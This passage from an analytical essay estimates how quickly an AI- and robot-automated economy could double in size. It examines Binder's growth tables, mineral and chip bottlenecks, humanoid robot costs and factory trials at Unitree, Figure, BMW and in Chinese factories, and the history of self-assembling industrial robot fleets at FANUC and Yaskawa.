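| | Plants run as now | Around the clock, with normal downtime | Every hour of every week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Robots and computing | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Mining and fossil fuels need twice the capital | 16 | 12 | 7 |
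| Construction and delivery delays | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| Some output goes to consumption | 36 | 26 | 15 |

Longer running hours help so much because the same factory produces more without new capital. Binder's depreciation data are based on wear per year, regardless of how many hours a machine runs. If all equipment wore out in proportion to use, the fastest free-labour case would slow only from 6 months to about 6.4 months.

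The delays in the table average one month for equipment and six months for structures. Since builders spend the money gradually, a six-month average corresponds to buildings that take about a year. Binder thinks robot crews could finish them in three to six months. Much longer delays would still allow rapid growth. If the delays averaged two years for structures and six months for equipment, an economy running around the clock would double in about a year and a half, before counting mining and consumption.

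Binder estimates that copper, iron and the other metals lengthen the doubling time by only about a week, partly because steel matters most and iron ore is plentiful. Doubling the world's capital would take roughly 800 million tonnes of copper, about as much as people have ever mined, because nearly all of that copper is still in use. Miners would have to use ore with 0.37% copper instead of about 0.5%, and they would need 40% more capital per tonne. If the economy were five times today's size, they would need twice as much. Binder's estimate answers much of the worry about ore grades that Davidson and Hadshar's readers raised, but not the worry about how long exploration takes.

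Oil is a more serious constraint. Doubling the capital stock would take 700 billion to a trillion of the 1.5 trillion recoverable barrels left, and a fivefold increase would take more than all of them, so the economy would have to switch to coal and gas or to electricity. Binder estimates that with plants running around the clock and no construction delays, the economy would double in about 18 months on solar panels with four hours of battery storage, or 17 months on nuclear power, both at the costs expected for 2030. With fossil fuels it would take 11 months. A reader pointed out that four hours of storage is far too little for a reliable solar supply, and Binder agreed.

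The mining and fuel row in the table is too optimistic for an economy that gives up fossil fuels. Binder intends the doubled capital to cover the switch to renewable power as well as poorer ores, but it adds only about a month to the doubling time, while his own solar and nuclear estimates add six months or more. In the essay, he says electrification at today's costs would bring the doubling time closer to two years than one.

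Consumption has the largest effect. Accounting for it with a standard economic model of how people trade consumption now against more later roughly doubles the doubling time, as the last row shows. Under the simpler assumption that the economy reinvests half of its output, Binder gets a doubling time of 20 months.

Binder suspects that competition would push reinvestment higher. Suppose two countries start at the same size and could both grow at 0.8 a year, but one reinvests everything and the other only half. After two years, the first produces about twice as much. That gives rivals a strong incentive to reinvest, but how much people would actually save is a guess about politics and behaviour that can't be calculated from a production table.

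The underlying growth rates don't depend much on the choice of country. Using coarser data for 18 rich countries, Binder finds free-labour doubling times that mostly range from one year in France to 1.8 years in Germany, with the United States at 1.3. He excludes Ireland and the United Kingdom because of problems with their data. He couldn't find reliable figures for China but expects somewhat faster growth there, because its industry uses more labour and less capital.

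### From today's economy to the fastest one

Once AI can do all the work, an economy would still need time to reach its maximum growth rate, because today's economy makes plenty of consumer goods but too few machine tools, and it has almost no capable robots. Binder therefore also models the transition, using a simpler version of the tables with 71 industries. An imaginary planner decides where to invest but must let people keep consuming as much as they do today.

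Binder uses the output of utilities, mainly electricity, as a rough measure of the size of the economy, because everything needs energy and power stations are slow to expand. With plants running as they do now, this output takes 4.3 years to double. Running them around the clock cuts that to 2.4 years, and the next doubling takes 1.4 years. Construction delays of a few months lengthen the first doubling to about four years.

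The robot fleet starts near zero. With plants running around the clock and robots at $30,000 each, it passes 20 million around year 4. If each robot replaces four workers, that fleet does the work of 80 million people. It then doubles about once a year, in step with the rest of the economy, and reaches hundreds of millions by year 8 (four doublings of 20 million make 320 million).

The fleet grows faster than that in the first few years because it draws on the factories and materials of the existing economy. This early growth doesn't yet give a robot doubling time in the strict sense, for the same reason that the recent growth in humanoid production doesn't. Binder considers the early path broadly similar to Epoch AI's production forecasts. His robot figures assume that new factories work as soon as someone pays for them, so with realistic delays both milestones would probably come later.

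The amount people invest at the start has a limited effect on how soon the economy doubles. In a separate, much simpler model, Binder supposes that the old economy puts a fixed share of GDP into a new automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes. If the share is 13%, about what the United States now spends on physical capital, total output doubles in around five years. If it is 0.1%, doubling takes about twelve years. The difference is only about seven years because the new sector doubles every year or so, and about seven doublings make up for a start 130 times smaller.

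### Production methods designed for robots

The estimate so far assumes that robots work in factories designed for people when labour was expensive. Binder next asks how fast the economy could grow if it changed its methods but used only technology that exists or has existed. He gives each industry its own construction and delivery delays, set to the shortest anyone has achieved, and starts from a doubling time of about 12 months.

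Without offices, drivers' cabs, payroll departments and everything else that serves human workers, the doubling time falls to between nine and ten months. Binder is most confident about this step. Better management, cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and more use of labour in place of machinery bring it down to around six months. A machine that lasts 30 years is a poor investment in an economy that doubles every year, because it would be a negligible part of the capital stock for almost all of its life. The limits on how much cheaper equipment could get are rough, because Binder took them from engineering estimates by the AI model Claude that are not based on measurements.

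Some of the best production methods for fast growth are old. The maximum growth rate of the US economy has more than halved since 1947, because manufacturers replaced workers with machinery that takes longer to reproduce. With cheap robot labour, a steel mill with many workers and little equipment would be the better choice again. When Binder chooses the best method from five different years for each of 97 goods, and adds most of the other improvements, the economy doubles in under five months.

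His overall range is four to eight months. Robot costs would matter more in this economy than in the earlier table, because the gains come partly from using more labour and less of everything else. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder also finds that new technology could make growth even faster.

### Could advanced chips hold everything back?

A reader of the series suggested that advanced semiconductors might be the main bottleneck, because doubling their production every year could be hard with current technology. The reader thought this probably wouldn't prevent a fairly fast industrial explosion but wanted to see it analysed.

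Binder answered that chips are only a small part of the physical capital, even on pessimistic assumptions about their cost, and that the economy could compensate for long lead times by building a larger chip industry. The reader wasn't convinced that more money could do this in such a complex industry, and thought chips might become the bottleneck by the fourth doubling if not at the first. Binder conceded that he hadn't investigated this in detail and that his tables could be hiding the problem inside a larger industry. Another commenter said that the lithography machines for the most advanced chips may be hard to multiply quickly, but that production of older kinds of chips should be much easier to expand.

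The reader has the stronger argument, at least for later doublings. Even a cheap input can delay everything else if nobody can make more of it in time. Binder's industry-by-industry delays include the start-up time of chip factories, and they hardly change his overall result. But he assumes that AI shortens those delays to the shortest on record, and he doesn't show whether the makers of lithography machines could keep up.

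Under Binder's assumptions, a robot that works around the clock needs a full 10^15 operations per second, so one eight-chip server can control about 30 robots. The first 20 million robots would need more than 5 million AI chips, and 320 million robots would need about 85 million, not counting chips for office work. If matching a human brain takes ten times as much computing as Carlsmith's central estimate, the first 20 million robots would need over 50 million chips.

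## What humanoid robots cost and how much work they do

Davidson and Hadshar assume a robot that costs $100,000, and Binder assumes one that costs $30,000. Both robots would do a person's job day and night. No such robot exists yet, but manufacturers now sell thousands of humanoids a year, and some have worked in factories. The records of these humanoids suggest that they can cost much less to make than Davidson and Hadshar or Binder assume, but that today's models do far less work.

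### Unitree's prices and production costs

The most detailed cost figures come from the prospectus for the stock-market listing of Unitree (宇树科技), a Chinese company that sold 5,215 humanoids in 2025, *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书* (2026). The production costs in the table are Unitree's cost of sales for humanoids divided by the number it sold. The table also includes a list price from Gasgoo's *Unitree Wins IPO Approval as Robot Makers Face Tougher Profit Challenges*. It converts yuan to dollars at 6.8 to 1, the rate in Global Times' *Shanghai Stock Exchange to review Unitree Robotics IPO on June 1* (2026).

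| Cost or price of one Unitree humanoid | Yuan | Dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Starting list price of the medium-sized G1, May 2024 | 85,000 | 12,500 |
| Average selling price, 2025 | 166,400 | 24,500 |
| Average production cost, 2025 | 61,300 | 9,000 |
| Average selling price of the full-size H1, 2023 | 593,400 | 87,300 |
| Average production cost of the H1, 2023 | 73,200 | 10,800 |

In 2025 Unitree sold its humanoids for $24,500 each, 2.7 times the $9,000 they cost to make. A factory owner who buys one has to earn back the full price. For a fleet that copies itself, the production cost is more relevant, because the seller's profit uses up no steel, motors or labour.

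The $9,000 leaves out research, sales and administration. If we assign humanoids part of those expenses in proportion to their revenue, and ignore a large one-off award of shares to staff, each robot costs about $13,900. Most of the extra $4,900 comes from expenses that Unitree could spread over more robots if it increased production.

The H1 figures may help explain why people so often put the cost of a humanoid near $100,000. Unitree sold only five H1s in 2023, when hardly anyone else offered a humanoid, and 88% of the price was gross profit. Five robots are too few to give a reliable production cost, so the 2024 sales are a better guide. Unitree sold 412 humanoids that year, a mix of H1s and cheaper G1s. They cost an average of about $11,800 each to make, so an H1 must have cost more than that.

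Unitree's costs may be unusually low because it designs and assembles its own motors and joints, and its humanoids share parts with the robot dogs it sells in much larger numbers. Unitree's prospectus compares its margins with those of two other Chinese makers. UBTech, which earned 41% of its 2025 revenue from humanoids, had a gross margin of 38% across all its products. Leju, which earned most of its revenue from full-size humanoids, had a gross margin of 41%. At those margins, a humanoid that sells for $100,000 would cost about $60,000 to make.

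Materials and bought-in parts account for 82% of Unitree's production costs across all its products, factory labour for 8% and manufacturing overheads for 10%. The overheads should include the cost of Unitree's own factories, so those factories account for at most a tenth of the cost of making a robot, which is at the low end of the factory shares in the amortisation table above. But the 82% also includes the cost of suppliers' factories and labour. If robots did all of Unitree's factory work for free, its production costs would fall by only 8%, and any larger saving would have to come from its suppliers.

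### Why a $12,500 humanoid isn't the robot in the estimates

Most of Unitree's humanoids are much less capable than the estimates assume. Its bestseller, the G1, is about as tall as a child. The range also includes two full-size models and a compact one, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone*. Unitree says its humanoids are used for research, software development, teaching, performances and services. It also warns investors that demand from companies that rent robots out may fade. A university can get good value from a robot that walks well and accepts new software, even if the robot never does paid work.

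Hands are a large part of the difference. Unitree sells dexterous hands separately, so many of the robots in its average may not have them. Denain and Rivière also leave highly dexterous hands out of their list of humanoid parts. They note that Tesla's current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators (the motor units that move joints) in each hand. If other makers used that many, a humanoid could need three or more times as many precision gears.

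*Unitree IPO shows a real hardware business* (Hernández Dalas, 2026) cites a McKinsey estimate that actuation makes up 40 to 60% of the cost of a humanoid's parts. For the average Unitree robot, that is about $3,000 to $4,400. If better hands tripled the actuation cost, the robot would cost roughly $15,000 to $18,000 to make. Finger actuators are smaller than those in a hip or knee and might be cheaper, though small precision parts can also be expensive.

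A full-size body, stronger joints and a longer working life would raise the cost further. Even so, Binder's $30,000 looks plausible as a production cost, and $100,000 looks high for a mass-produced robot. If only cost mattered, the payback estimates would be cautious.

### Figure's robots at BMW

Two robots made by the American company Figure loaded sheet metal at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. They took parts from racks and placed them on a fixture, where conventional robot arms welded them. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports an 11-month deployment in which the robots worked ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday, ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 parts. Assembly Magazine (2025) gives the same totals for the two robots together.

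The job required the robot to complete a cycle in 84 seconds, including 37 seconds to load three parts. The robot had to place each part within 5 millimetres of its correct position. Figure aimed for the robot to load all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles, and to finish each shift without a person having to pause or reset it. Figure published these targets but not how often the robots met them.

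A ten-hour shift has time for almost 430 cycles, so the robot could misload about four times per shift and still roughly meet the 99% success target. To need no help, it would have to notice and correct those mistakes itself.

At three parts per cycle, 90,000 parts make 30,000 cycles, which matches the 30,000 cars that Figure says the robots helped to produce. Over 1,250 hours, that averages one cycle every 150 seconds, or 56% of the required pace. The robots may have moved faster than this and spent the rest of the time waiting for the line, so the 56% measures their hourly output, not their speed.

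The two robots also ran for only 1,250 hours over 11 months, or about 26 hours a week combined. Much of that period went to testing, and Figure describes only six months of daily running. The ten-hour shift gives 50 hours a week, or 2,600 hours a year, which is more than a full-time employee works but less than a third of the 8,760 hours in a year.

All of these numbers come from Figure. BMW's view is favourable but includes no measurements. In Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Retooling & Maintenance at BMW*, Ulrich Wieland, the plant's head of production control and logistics, calls the pilot successful and looks forward to using the next model, Figure 03. The new robot will put parts in order for the assembly line instead of loading the welding fixture. BMW's interest in using another model is reasonable evidence that the robots were useful or promising, but it doesn't show whether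 they were cheaper than people.

### Trials in Chinese factories

Aitu, a Chinese company that makes sewing equipment, has been testing humanoids in garment factories, where they pick up pieces of cut fabric and position them for sewing machines. This is hard for a robot because cloth is soft and slips. In Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026), Aitu reports that the robots successfully separate pieces 97% of the time for one type of product and one fabric. The company estimates that a robot could pay for itself in about 18 months.

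A month earlier, Aitu's chief executive, Zhang Hanwen, had told the Chinese outlet Tide News (潮新闻) that the robots worked at only 20 to 30% of a person's efficiency and could do only simple loading and unloading (*人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？*, 2026). At a trade fair, the outlet's reporter watched a robot take ten seconds to move a piece of cloth to a table.

The 18-month payback, a manufacturer's forecast about its own product, is hard to reconcile with that efficiency. In 18 months, a robot that does a quarter of a worker's job on a single shift produces as much as the worker does in four and a half months. To pay for itself in that time, it would have to cost less than four and a half months of the worker's pay. If it ran for three shifts, it could cost a little over a year's pay. Aitu may expect long hours or faster robots, or its customers may value the work at more than the wage because they can't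 find enough workers.

The 3% failure rate could also substantially reduce the labor the robot saves. If each attempt takes ten seconds, the robot fails about 11 times an hour. Suppose a person needs half a minute to sort out each failure. That takes up 9% of the person's time, which is more than a third of what the robot contributes if it does a quarter of a worker's job. The loss would be much smaller if the robot could usually just try again.

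The fastest robot in these trials is the G2, an industrial robot from PIABOT Robotics. On a line that makes seat-belt parts, it cut threads into holes in as little as 12.9 seconds per cycle, compared with about 18 for a worker. Xinhua calls this an efficiency gain of roughly one-third. Output per hour would rise by about 40% if the robot could sustain its best time. In another trial, at an electronics manufacturer, the G2 completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error, according to the company. That result would make an error rate above about 0.13% unlikely if conditions stayed the same. But a company can choose which trial to publicise, and eight hours is too short to assess wear.

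Some evidence suggests that these published results are better than usual. Manufacturers repeatedly turned away a Tide News reporter who wanted to see humanoids at work, most often because the robots were back in the laboratory for adjustment. Robots training at a Zeekr car factory had also gone back for retuning. Cycle times and success rates don't include time in the laboratory, but the robot's owner still pays for it.

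Companies are ordering humanoids anyway. The same article reports that the sewing-machine maker Jack Technology has ordered 2,000 and that the carmaker BYD plans to put more than 20,000 of its own in its factories during 2026. These plans show that buyers expect the robots to become useful, though early buyers may also want the data and experience.

### Three shifts and double productivity

Davidson and Hadshar's robot does the work of six people, because it works three shifts at twice the average worker's productivity. The table compares this with the factory records, assuming a full-time worker works 2,000 hours a year. Each figure in the last column applies only to the task in the first column of its row.

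| Robot and task | Speed relative to a worker | Running time | Workers replaced on this task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 02, loading sheet metal | At most 1 | Ten hours a day, five days a week | At most 1.3 |
| Aitu, handling fabric | 0.2 to 0.3 | If it ran one shift | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| Aitu, handling fabric | 0.2 to 0.3 | If it ran three shifts | 0.6 to 0.9 |
| G2, cutting threads | Up to 1.4 | If it ran three shifts | Up to 4.2 |
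| Davidson and Hadshar's robot, all physical work | 2 | Three shifts | 6 |

The tripling for longer hours is the more plausible of the two. Robots don't need sleep, and in 2026 Figure livestreamed its humanoids sorting parcels day and night. The robots at BMW may have worked ten-hour shifts only because that was when the plant wanted the work done. But a robot can work the extra hours only if the rest of the factory is running too.

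Robots also need time to charge, and one that charges for one hour in every five is available for about 7,000 hours a year, before any repairs. For a robot that would otherwise replace three shifts of workers, charging would reduce the multiplier from three to perhaps two and a half. Swapping batteries or alternating two robots would keep the job going, but alternating doubles the number of robots each job needs.

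Little evidence supports a doubling of productivity. Only the G2 beats a worker, by 40% at best and on one repetitive task. Working faster than the surrounding machines also adds no output. If the welding line at BMW takes new parts every 84 seconds, a robot that could load them in half the time would have to wait for the line. To get twice the output, BMW would have to speed up the whole line or give the robot a second job nearby.

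The table overstates the output of all the real robots, because human-equivalent output also depends on the share of tasks a robot can do. Lou Lingtong, Aitu's general manager, told Xinhua that humanoids can perform individual steps well but can't run a whole production process without people. A fleet can't build itself if its robots do 1.3 people's work at one station but can't do any other job in the factory.

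### How long a robot has to last

The simplest way to account for wear is to count the hours a robot must work to produce as much value as it cost. This number is the same whether the robot works one shift or three. The table uses Binder's value of $30 for an hour of human work and leaves out upkeep and supervision.

| Cost of the robot | At a worker's pace | At 56% of that pace | At 25% of that pace |
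|---|---|---|---|
| $9,000 (Unitree's average production cost) | 300 hours | 540 hours | 1,200 hours |
| $24,500 (Unitree's average selling price) | 820 hours | 1,460 hours | 3,270 hours |
| $100,000 | 3,330 hours | 5,950 hours | 13,330 hours |

The two robots at BMW ran for a total of about 1,250 hours, or about 625 hours each (26 days non-stop) if they shared the work equally. At 56% of a worker's pace, a $9,000 robot would have paid for itself in that time, but a $100,000 robot would have recovered only a small fraction of its price. Payback would take longer where wages are lower, as in Chinese garment factories.

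We can't tell from the BMW pilot how long a humanoid can last, because Figure retired the Figure 02 when it had a better model and reports few hardware failures. The forearm failed most often. It has to move in three directions and hold electronics and cables in a small space that gets hot. In the Figure 03, the company removed a circuit board and the moving cables from the wrist.

Retiring a robot early raises the cost of using it. If each new model makes the last one obsolete within a year or two, an owner has only that long to recover the purchase price. This matters less for a self-copying fleet, because an older robot can keep working as long as its output is worth more than its upkeep.

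Durability matters more when robots work around the clock, because they wear out sooner. The $100,000 example robot from the first section works 8,000 hours a year, and without wear, a fleet of them doubles in 3.5 months. If the robots last 20,000 working hours on average, doubling takes just over four months. At 10,000 hours it takes about five months, and at 5,000 hours more than ten. Below about 3,300 hours, the fleet shrinks. These figures again assume a constant failure rate, so they are somewhat pessimistic. Replacing worn forearms instead of whole robots would also make the fleet grow much faster.

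### The cost of running the AI

Robots such as the Figure 02 carry their own main computer, so their price already includes some of the cost of running their AI. A robot that can do any manual job may need much more computing. Binder estimates that a $425,000 server controls about 30 robots working around the clock, or about $14,000 per robot, which is more than Unitree spends on making the robot itself.

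The server is a small running cost. Spread over five years of 8,000 hours each, it comes to about 35 cents per robot-hour, plus electricity, compared with $30 an hour for a human worker. But if a fleet is to double within a year, its owners have to pay for the whole server up front, as they do for factories. Adding $14,000 to the cost of the $100,000 robot lengthens its payback time from 5 months to 5.7 months. If the AI needed ten times as much computing, the payback time would be about 12 months.

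The cost of developing the AI is separate and can be spread over more robots as the fleet grows. Unitree spent about 15 million yuan on rented computing and cloud services for research in 2025, or roughly $430 for each humanoid it sold.

### Did the Figure 02 pay for itself?

The Figure 02 has the longest working record of the robots covered here, but Figure doesn't give its price. The calculation below assumes $100,000, and the yearly upkeep of 10% of that price is a guess. It also assumes that each robot replaced one worker for every hour it ran, although the robots' average output was well below the required pace. One column is based on the pilot as it happened, and the other assumes a single robot works the ten-hour shift all year.

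| Input | The pilot, two robots | One robot on a full schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Cost, P | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Hours a year | 1,364 | 2,600 |
| Value of an hour's work | $30 | $30 |
| Value of a year's work, V | $40,900 | $78,000 |
| Upkeep, M | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Payback time, P / (V − M) | 9.6 years | 1.5 years |

The robots in the pilot did work worth at most $37,500 before upkeep, less than a fifth of their assumed cost of $200,000, and then Figure retired them. Any time engineers spent watching or resetting them would make the result worse. A low return isn't very surprising, since the purpose of a pilot is to learn.

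A robot on a full schedule could pay for itself in about 18 months if it kept up with the line, needed almost no help and lasted 3,800 working hours. The pilot's robots ran for a third of that time in total, or about a sixth each if they shared the work equally. A robot with 56% of a worker's output would take three years to pay for itself and would have to last 7,700 hours.

The robot's net output of $68,000 a year would allow a growth rate of 0.68 a year. If the robot lasted 10,000 hours, or almost four years on this schedule, wear would reduce that rate to 0.42. A fleet of such robots would then earn enough to double in about 20 months, not counting any delays in building factories. The fleet would still depend on people for nearly everything, because these robots can only load sheet metal.

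The result depends heavily on the robot's cost. If a machine that cost $9,000 to make could do the same job on the same schedule, it would do $9,000 worth of work in six weeks, recovering its cost as fast as Binder's robot while working less than a third of the hours. But nobody has shown that a small, cheap humanoid could do the BMW job for even six weeks.

### What better AI could change

The payback estimates assume much better AI control than robots have in 2026, so the slowness and clumsiness of those robots is weak evidence against the estimates. Problems that even perfect control wouldn't fix are stronger evidence.

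Better control would probably fix much of what went wrong in the Chinese trials. Tan Dapeng, an engineering dean at Zhejiang University of Technology, told Tide News that humanoids still need to become more autonomous, more stable and better at handling the unexpected. Tan gave the example of tightening a screw, where the robot has to line up the threads. When a nut is slightly the wrong size, an experienced mechanic adjusts the angle by hand. Experienced workers also know what an unusual vibration or noise from a machine means. These skills are mostly perception and judgement, and an AI that had them would also need fewer trips back to the laboratory.

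Aitu's robot needs a different hand for each type of job, and the company wants a single pair that can do all of them, including guiding cloth through a sewing machine. Building that pair may take better fingers and touch sensors as well as better software. But Denain and Rivière point out that software often makes up for simple hardware. The robotics company Physical Intelligence, for example, has done high-precision tasks with plain grippers. Denain and Rivière also expect much of the early demand to come from warehouses, logistics and light manufacturing, where robots can manage without fully dexterous hands.

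AI can do less about heat, worn gears, broken cables and flat batteries. Gentler movements might make a forearm last longer, and AI engineers might design a better one, but someone would still have to build it and run it for thousands of hours to find out whether it lasts. If AI tripled a robot's working hours and doubled its speed, a joint that wears out after a certain number of movements would last a sixth as long. The robot would do the same total work before it failed, so the extra hours and speed would not help a robot that wears out before it repays its cost.

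## Industrial robot arms: a fleet that already helps to build itself

Industrial robot arms are the oldest mass-produced robots, and they already help to make more arms. *Fanuc switches to robot assembly* (Hartley, 1983) reported that the Japanese robot maker FANUC was using many robots to assemble motors in a new factory. Unlike humanoids, arms have decades of records on prices, numbers and working lives, so we can compare the growth that the payback calculation predicts with the growth of a real fleet.

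### The last doubling took almost seven years

The 5 million industrial robots in use at the end of 2025 include machines that slide along rails as well as jointed arms. The International Federation of Robotics' *Record 2.7 million robots work in factories around the globe* (2020) put the fleet at 2.7 million at the end of 2019, up 12% in a year, which implies about 2.4 million at the end of 2018. The fleet would have passed 2.5 million in the spring of 2019 and taken about 6.7 years to double to 5 million.

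Davidson and Hadshar give a doubling time of six years, based on an earlier report of a fleet of 4 million robots. Growth has slowed since the 2010s. The fleet grew by 85% in the five years to 2019, equivalent to doubling every 5.6 years, and then took six years to grow by another 85%.

Annual installations of industrial robots barely changed from 2022 to 2024. *World Robotics 2025*, the statistical yearbook of the International Federation of Robotics (Müller, 2025), gives about 553,000 for 2022, 541,000 for 2023 and 542,000 for 2024. Installations then rose by about 60,000 in 2025, with China accounting for nearly all of the increase. The federation expects 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. At that growth rate, annual installations would take ten years to double.

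The size of the fleet is an estimate. Outside Japan, the federation adds up the last 12 years of installations and assumes that every robot retires at the end of its twelfth year. On that assumption, about 180,000 of the robots installed in 2025 only replaced old ones.

### What an arm costs once it works

The International Federation of Robotics' *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) values a year's installations at $16.7 billion. Divided among the 542,000 robots installed in 2024, that is about $31,000 each. Robohub's *2011 industrial and service robotics statistics* (2012) reports that manufacturers sold 166,000 robots for $8.5 billion in 2011, or about $51,000 each. The average price fell by 40% in 13 years, and by more than half after inflation. Some of the fall probably reflects a shift to smaller and simpler robots.

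Robot makers faced pressure on prices long before this. In *Systematic Survey on Industrial Robots*, Kodaira (2024) describes how Japanese customers demanded steep price cuts after the country's economic bubble burst, which drove some robot makers out of the market in the 1990s.

An arm can't do useful work on its own. The standard definition of an industrial robot excludes the gripper or welding tool at the end of the arm. The buyer also needs safety fences or sensors, fixtures to hold the parts, and engineers to install and program everything. A common rule of thumb is that the finished cell costs two to three times as much as the arm, but the ratio varies greatly from job to job.

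The table shows how many months a cell takes to pay for itself if it replaces one worker per shift. It uses Binder's figure of $30 an hour for human work and 2,000 hours a year per shift, and leaves out upkeep.

| What the buyer pays for | Cost | One shift | Three shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The arm alone | $31,000 | 6 months | 2 months |
| A cell at twice the price of the arm | $62,000 | 12 months | 4 months |
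| A cell at three times the price of the arm | $93,000 | 19 months | 6 months |

Counting the cost of the whole cell can lengthen the payback time from six months to more than a year and a half. Where an hour of work costs $10, all these times triple. However, much of the extra cost is engineering work that advanced AI might do cheaply. A fleet that copied itself would still have to make the grippers, fences and fixtures.

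### Arms last long enough to pay for themselves many times

The federation's 12-year service life may be too short. Müller cites a pilot study from 2000 in which the main manufacturers' answers suggested an average closer to 15 years. Tax rules in Germany and the United States let companies write robots off in five or six years, but owners can refurbish and keep using them. The new low-cost robots probably last less than five years.

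An arm that lasts 12 years works 24,000 hours if its factory runs one shift a day, or 72,000 if it runs three and the heavier use doesn't shorten the arm's life. No humanoid has a comparable record of operation. At $30 an hour, the $93,000 cell pays for itself in 3,100 hours, so even five years on a single shift would cover its cost three times over.

We can now put these figures into the growth formula from the first section. The $93,000 cell produces $60,000 of value a year on one shift, and a 12-year life takes about 8 percentage points off the growth rate:

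g = 60,000 / 93,000 − 1/12 = 0.56 per year

If the owners spent all of this value on more cells, the fleet would double in about 15 months. The real fleet took more than five times as long. At $10 an hour, the formula gives just over five years. This is much closer, but it doesn't confirm the estimate, because a car maker doesn't spend an arm's earnings on more arms once it has enough for its factory.

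### How FANUC's robots make robots

FANUC's factories near Mount Fuji have long been the standard example of robots that build robots. BLDGBLOG's *The Robot A Z* (2010) quotes a Businessweek article in which someone describes a factory floor the size of a football field with perhaps four people on it and calls the process "basically just robots reproducing themselves".

Industrial Automation India, a trade publication, similarly reports that some production lines run for weeks without people, and that people work mainly on design, programming, maintenance and supervision. FANUC's own descriptions are more modest. Its *NEWS 2023-Ⅲ* (2023) shows that people still do some of the assembly by hand. The table combines this newsletter with FANUC's *Introduction of Factories*, *Tsukuba Machining Factory* and *Full Automation Using ROBOTS*.

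| Stage | How FANUC does it |
|---|---|
| Motors | Robots do much of the fetching, assembly, testing and packing |
| Amplifiers that power the motors | Robots do every step, from mounting circuit boards to testing |
| Cabinets for robot controllers | In the original building, robots cut, bend, weld and paint the sheet metal |
| Machined robot parts | Robots load the machine tools and remove rough edges, but visual inspection and the inspection of screws are hard to automate |
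| Final assembly | Robot cells do some steps, and people do others with robots that tighten bolts |
| Testing | Finished robots travel automatically to a test area and run continuously |

The machining factory at Tsukuba, northeast of Tokyo, shows how much engineering this takes. Robots pick raw parts out of a jumbled pile, using a magnet or suction depending on the material, and change fingers to suit each shape. The cells run for long periods, including nights and weekends, with nobody there to restart them, so if a camera fails to find a part, the robot tries again instead of stopping the line. A conveyor carries the finished parts to the robot factory next door.

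That factory and the one at FANUC's headquarters can together make more than 15,000 robots a month, or 180,000 a year, which is about a third of all the industrial robots installed in 2023. FANUC raised the Tsukuba factory's capacity to about 50% above the original plan, partly by adding automated assembly cells and shortening the running tests.

The machining cells at Tsukuba contain only 52 to 78 robots. At full capacity, the two robot factories could make that many in under four hours. FANUC therefore has no shortage of robots to put in its factories. To double its output, it would need more machine tools, more purchased parts, more workers for the manual steps and, above all, more customers.

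FANUC makes an unusually large share of each robot itself, including the motors and controllers. But its list of factories includes none that make steel, chips, bearings or reducers, which are the precision gears between a motor and a joint. Denain and Rivière consider reducers the scarcest robot parts. FANUC presumably buys all four from other companies, so the robots in its own factories help with only the last part of a long supply chain.

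### Newer factories with more flexible robots

Yaskawa, another Japanese manufacturer, has begun to use robots that need less programming because they can plan their movements from broad instructions. Fukuoka Now's *Yaskawa uses AI robots to build AI robots* (2026) describes a factory in Kitakyushu, in full operation since July 2026, where these AI-equipped arms assemble others of the same kind. When an arm fails to fasten a screw, it tries again, which has raised the arms' success rate from 99% to more than 99.9%.

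If a machine has 100 screws and each attempt is independent, raising the success rate per screw from 99% to 99.9% increases the chance of fastening them all without help from 37% to 90%.

Fukuoka Prefecture's *Yaskawa Electric to Build New Factory for Robot Production* gives the planned cost of a Yaskawa factory in the same city, probably this one. The company expected to spend about 20 billion yen to raise its capacity by half, from 5,400 robots a month. At 150 yen to the dollar, that is roughly $4,000 for each extra robot it could make in a year.

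This helps with the amortisation problem that Shulman raises, as do Davidson and Hadshar. Spreading the factory's whole cost over its first year's robots would add only about $4,000 to each, or 13% of the average price of an arm. The factory makes robots from the motor parts onwards, but this figure leaves out the suppliers' factories, where most of the capital may be.

Humanoid makers have also started to advertise robots that build robots. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory* that robots at the new plant assist with manufacturing, testing and storage. At the advertised pace of one humanoid every ten minutes, the plant would make its planned annual output of 10,000 in about 1,700 hours. That is less than a year of single shifts, so the plant could multiply its output by running longer hours if it had enough parts and buyers.

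### Why the fleet has grown so slowly

For much of its history, FANUC could have made more robots than it sold. In July 2021 it was making about 8,000 a month and had capacity for 11,000, according to ProcessOnline's *FANUC produces 750,000th robot* (2021). FANUC America's *FANUC Marks Production of 500,000th Robot* (2017) announced the earlier milestone in November 2017, and said the company planned to nearly double capacity the following year. FANUC made the 250,000 robots between these milestones at an average of only about 5,700 a month. Parts shortages may have limited production at times, but limited demand is a simpler explanation for a gap that lasted years.

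Demand is limited because an arm is worth buying only for certain jobs. Car and electronics makers bought 47% of the robots installed in 2024. They make large numbers of identical products, so they can spread the cost of setting up a robot cell over many units. When car makers invest less, they buy fewer robots. Their purchases fell by 7% in 2024, partly because weak demand for electric cars reduced the need for new factories.

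A small workshop that changes products every week gets much less from the same arm, because someone has to set it up again for each product. Müller reports that only a small share of companies use robots, and that the specialist firms that design and install robot cells are "quite often the bottleneck". Factories worldwide have 177 robots for every 10,000 employees.

The remaining human work also limits how much partial automation can raise output without more workers. Suppose robots take over 90% of the work of making an arm and everything in it. If the same number of workers all move to the remaining 10%, output can rise tenfold, or a little over three doublings. Further growth then needs more people or more automation. This is why a fleet can help to build itself for forty years without growing exponentially on its own.

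A robot that could do any manual job wouldn't need a new cell for each product. A company could use it almost anywhere that people now do physical work, and it could also work for the suppliers. The slow growth of the arm fleet is therefore only weak evidence against a doubling time of about a year for such robots. It is much stronger evidence against so short a doubling time for robots that can do most jobs but not all of them, because they would still need people to help make more robots, even if they quickly paid for themselves in the jobs they can do.

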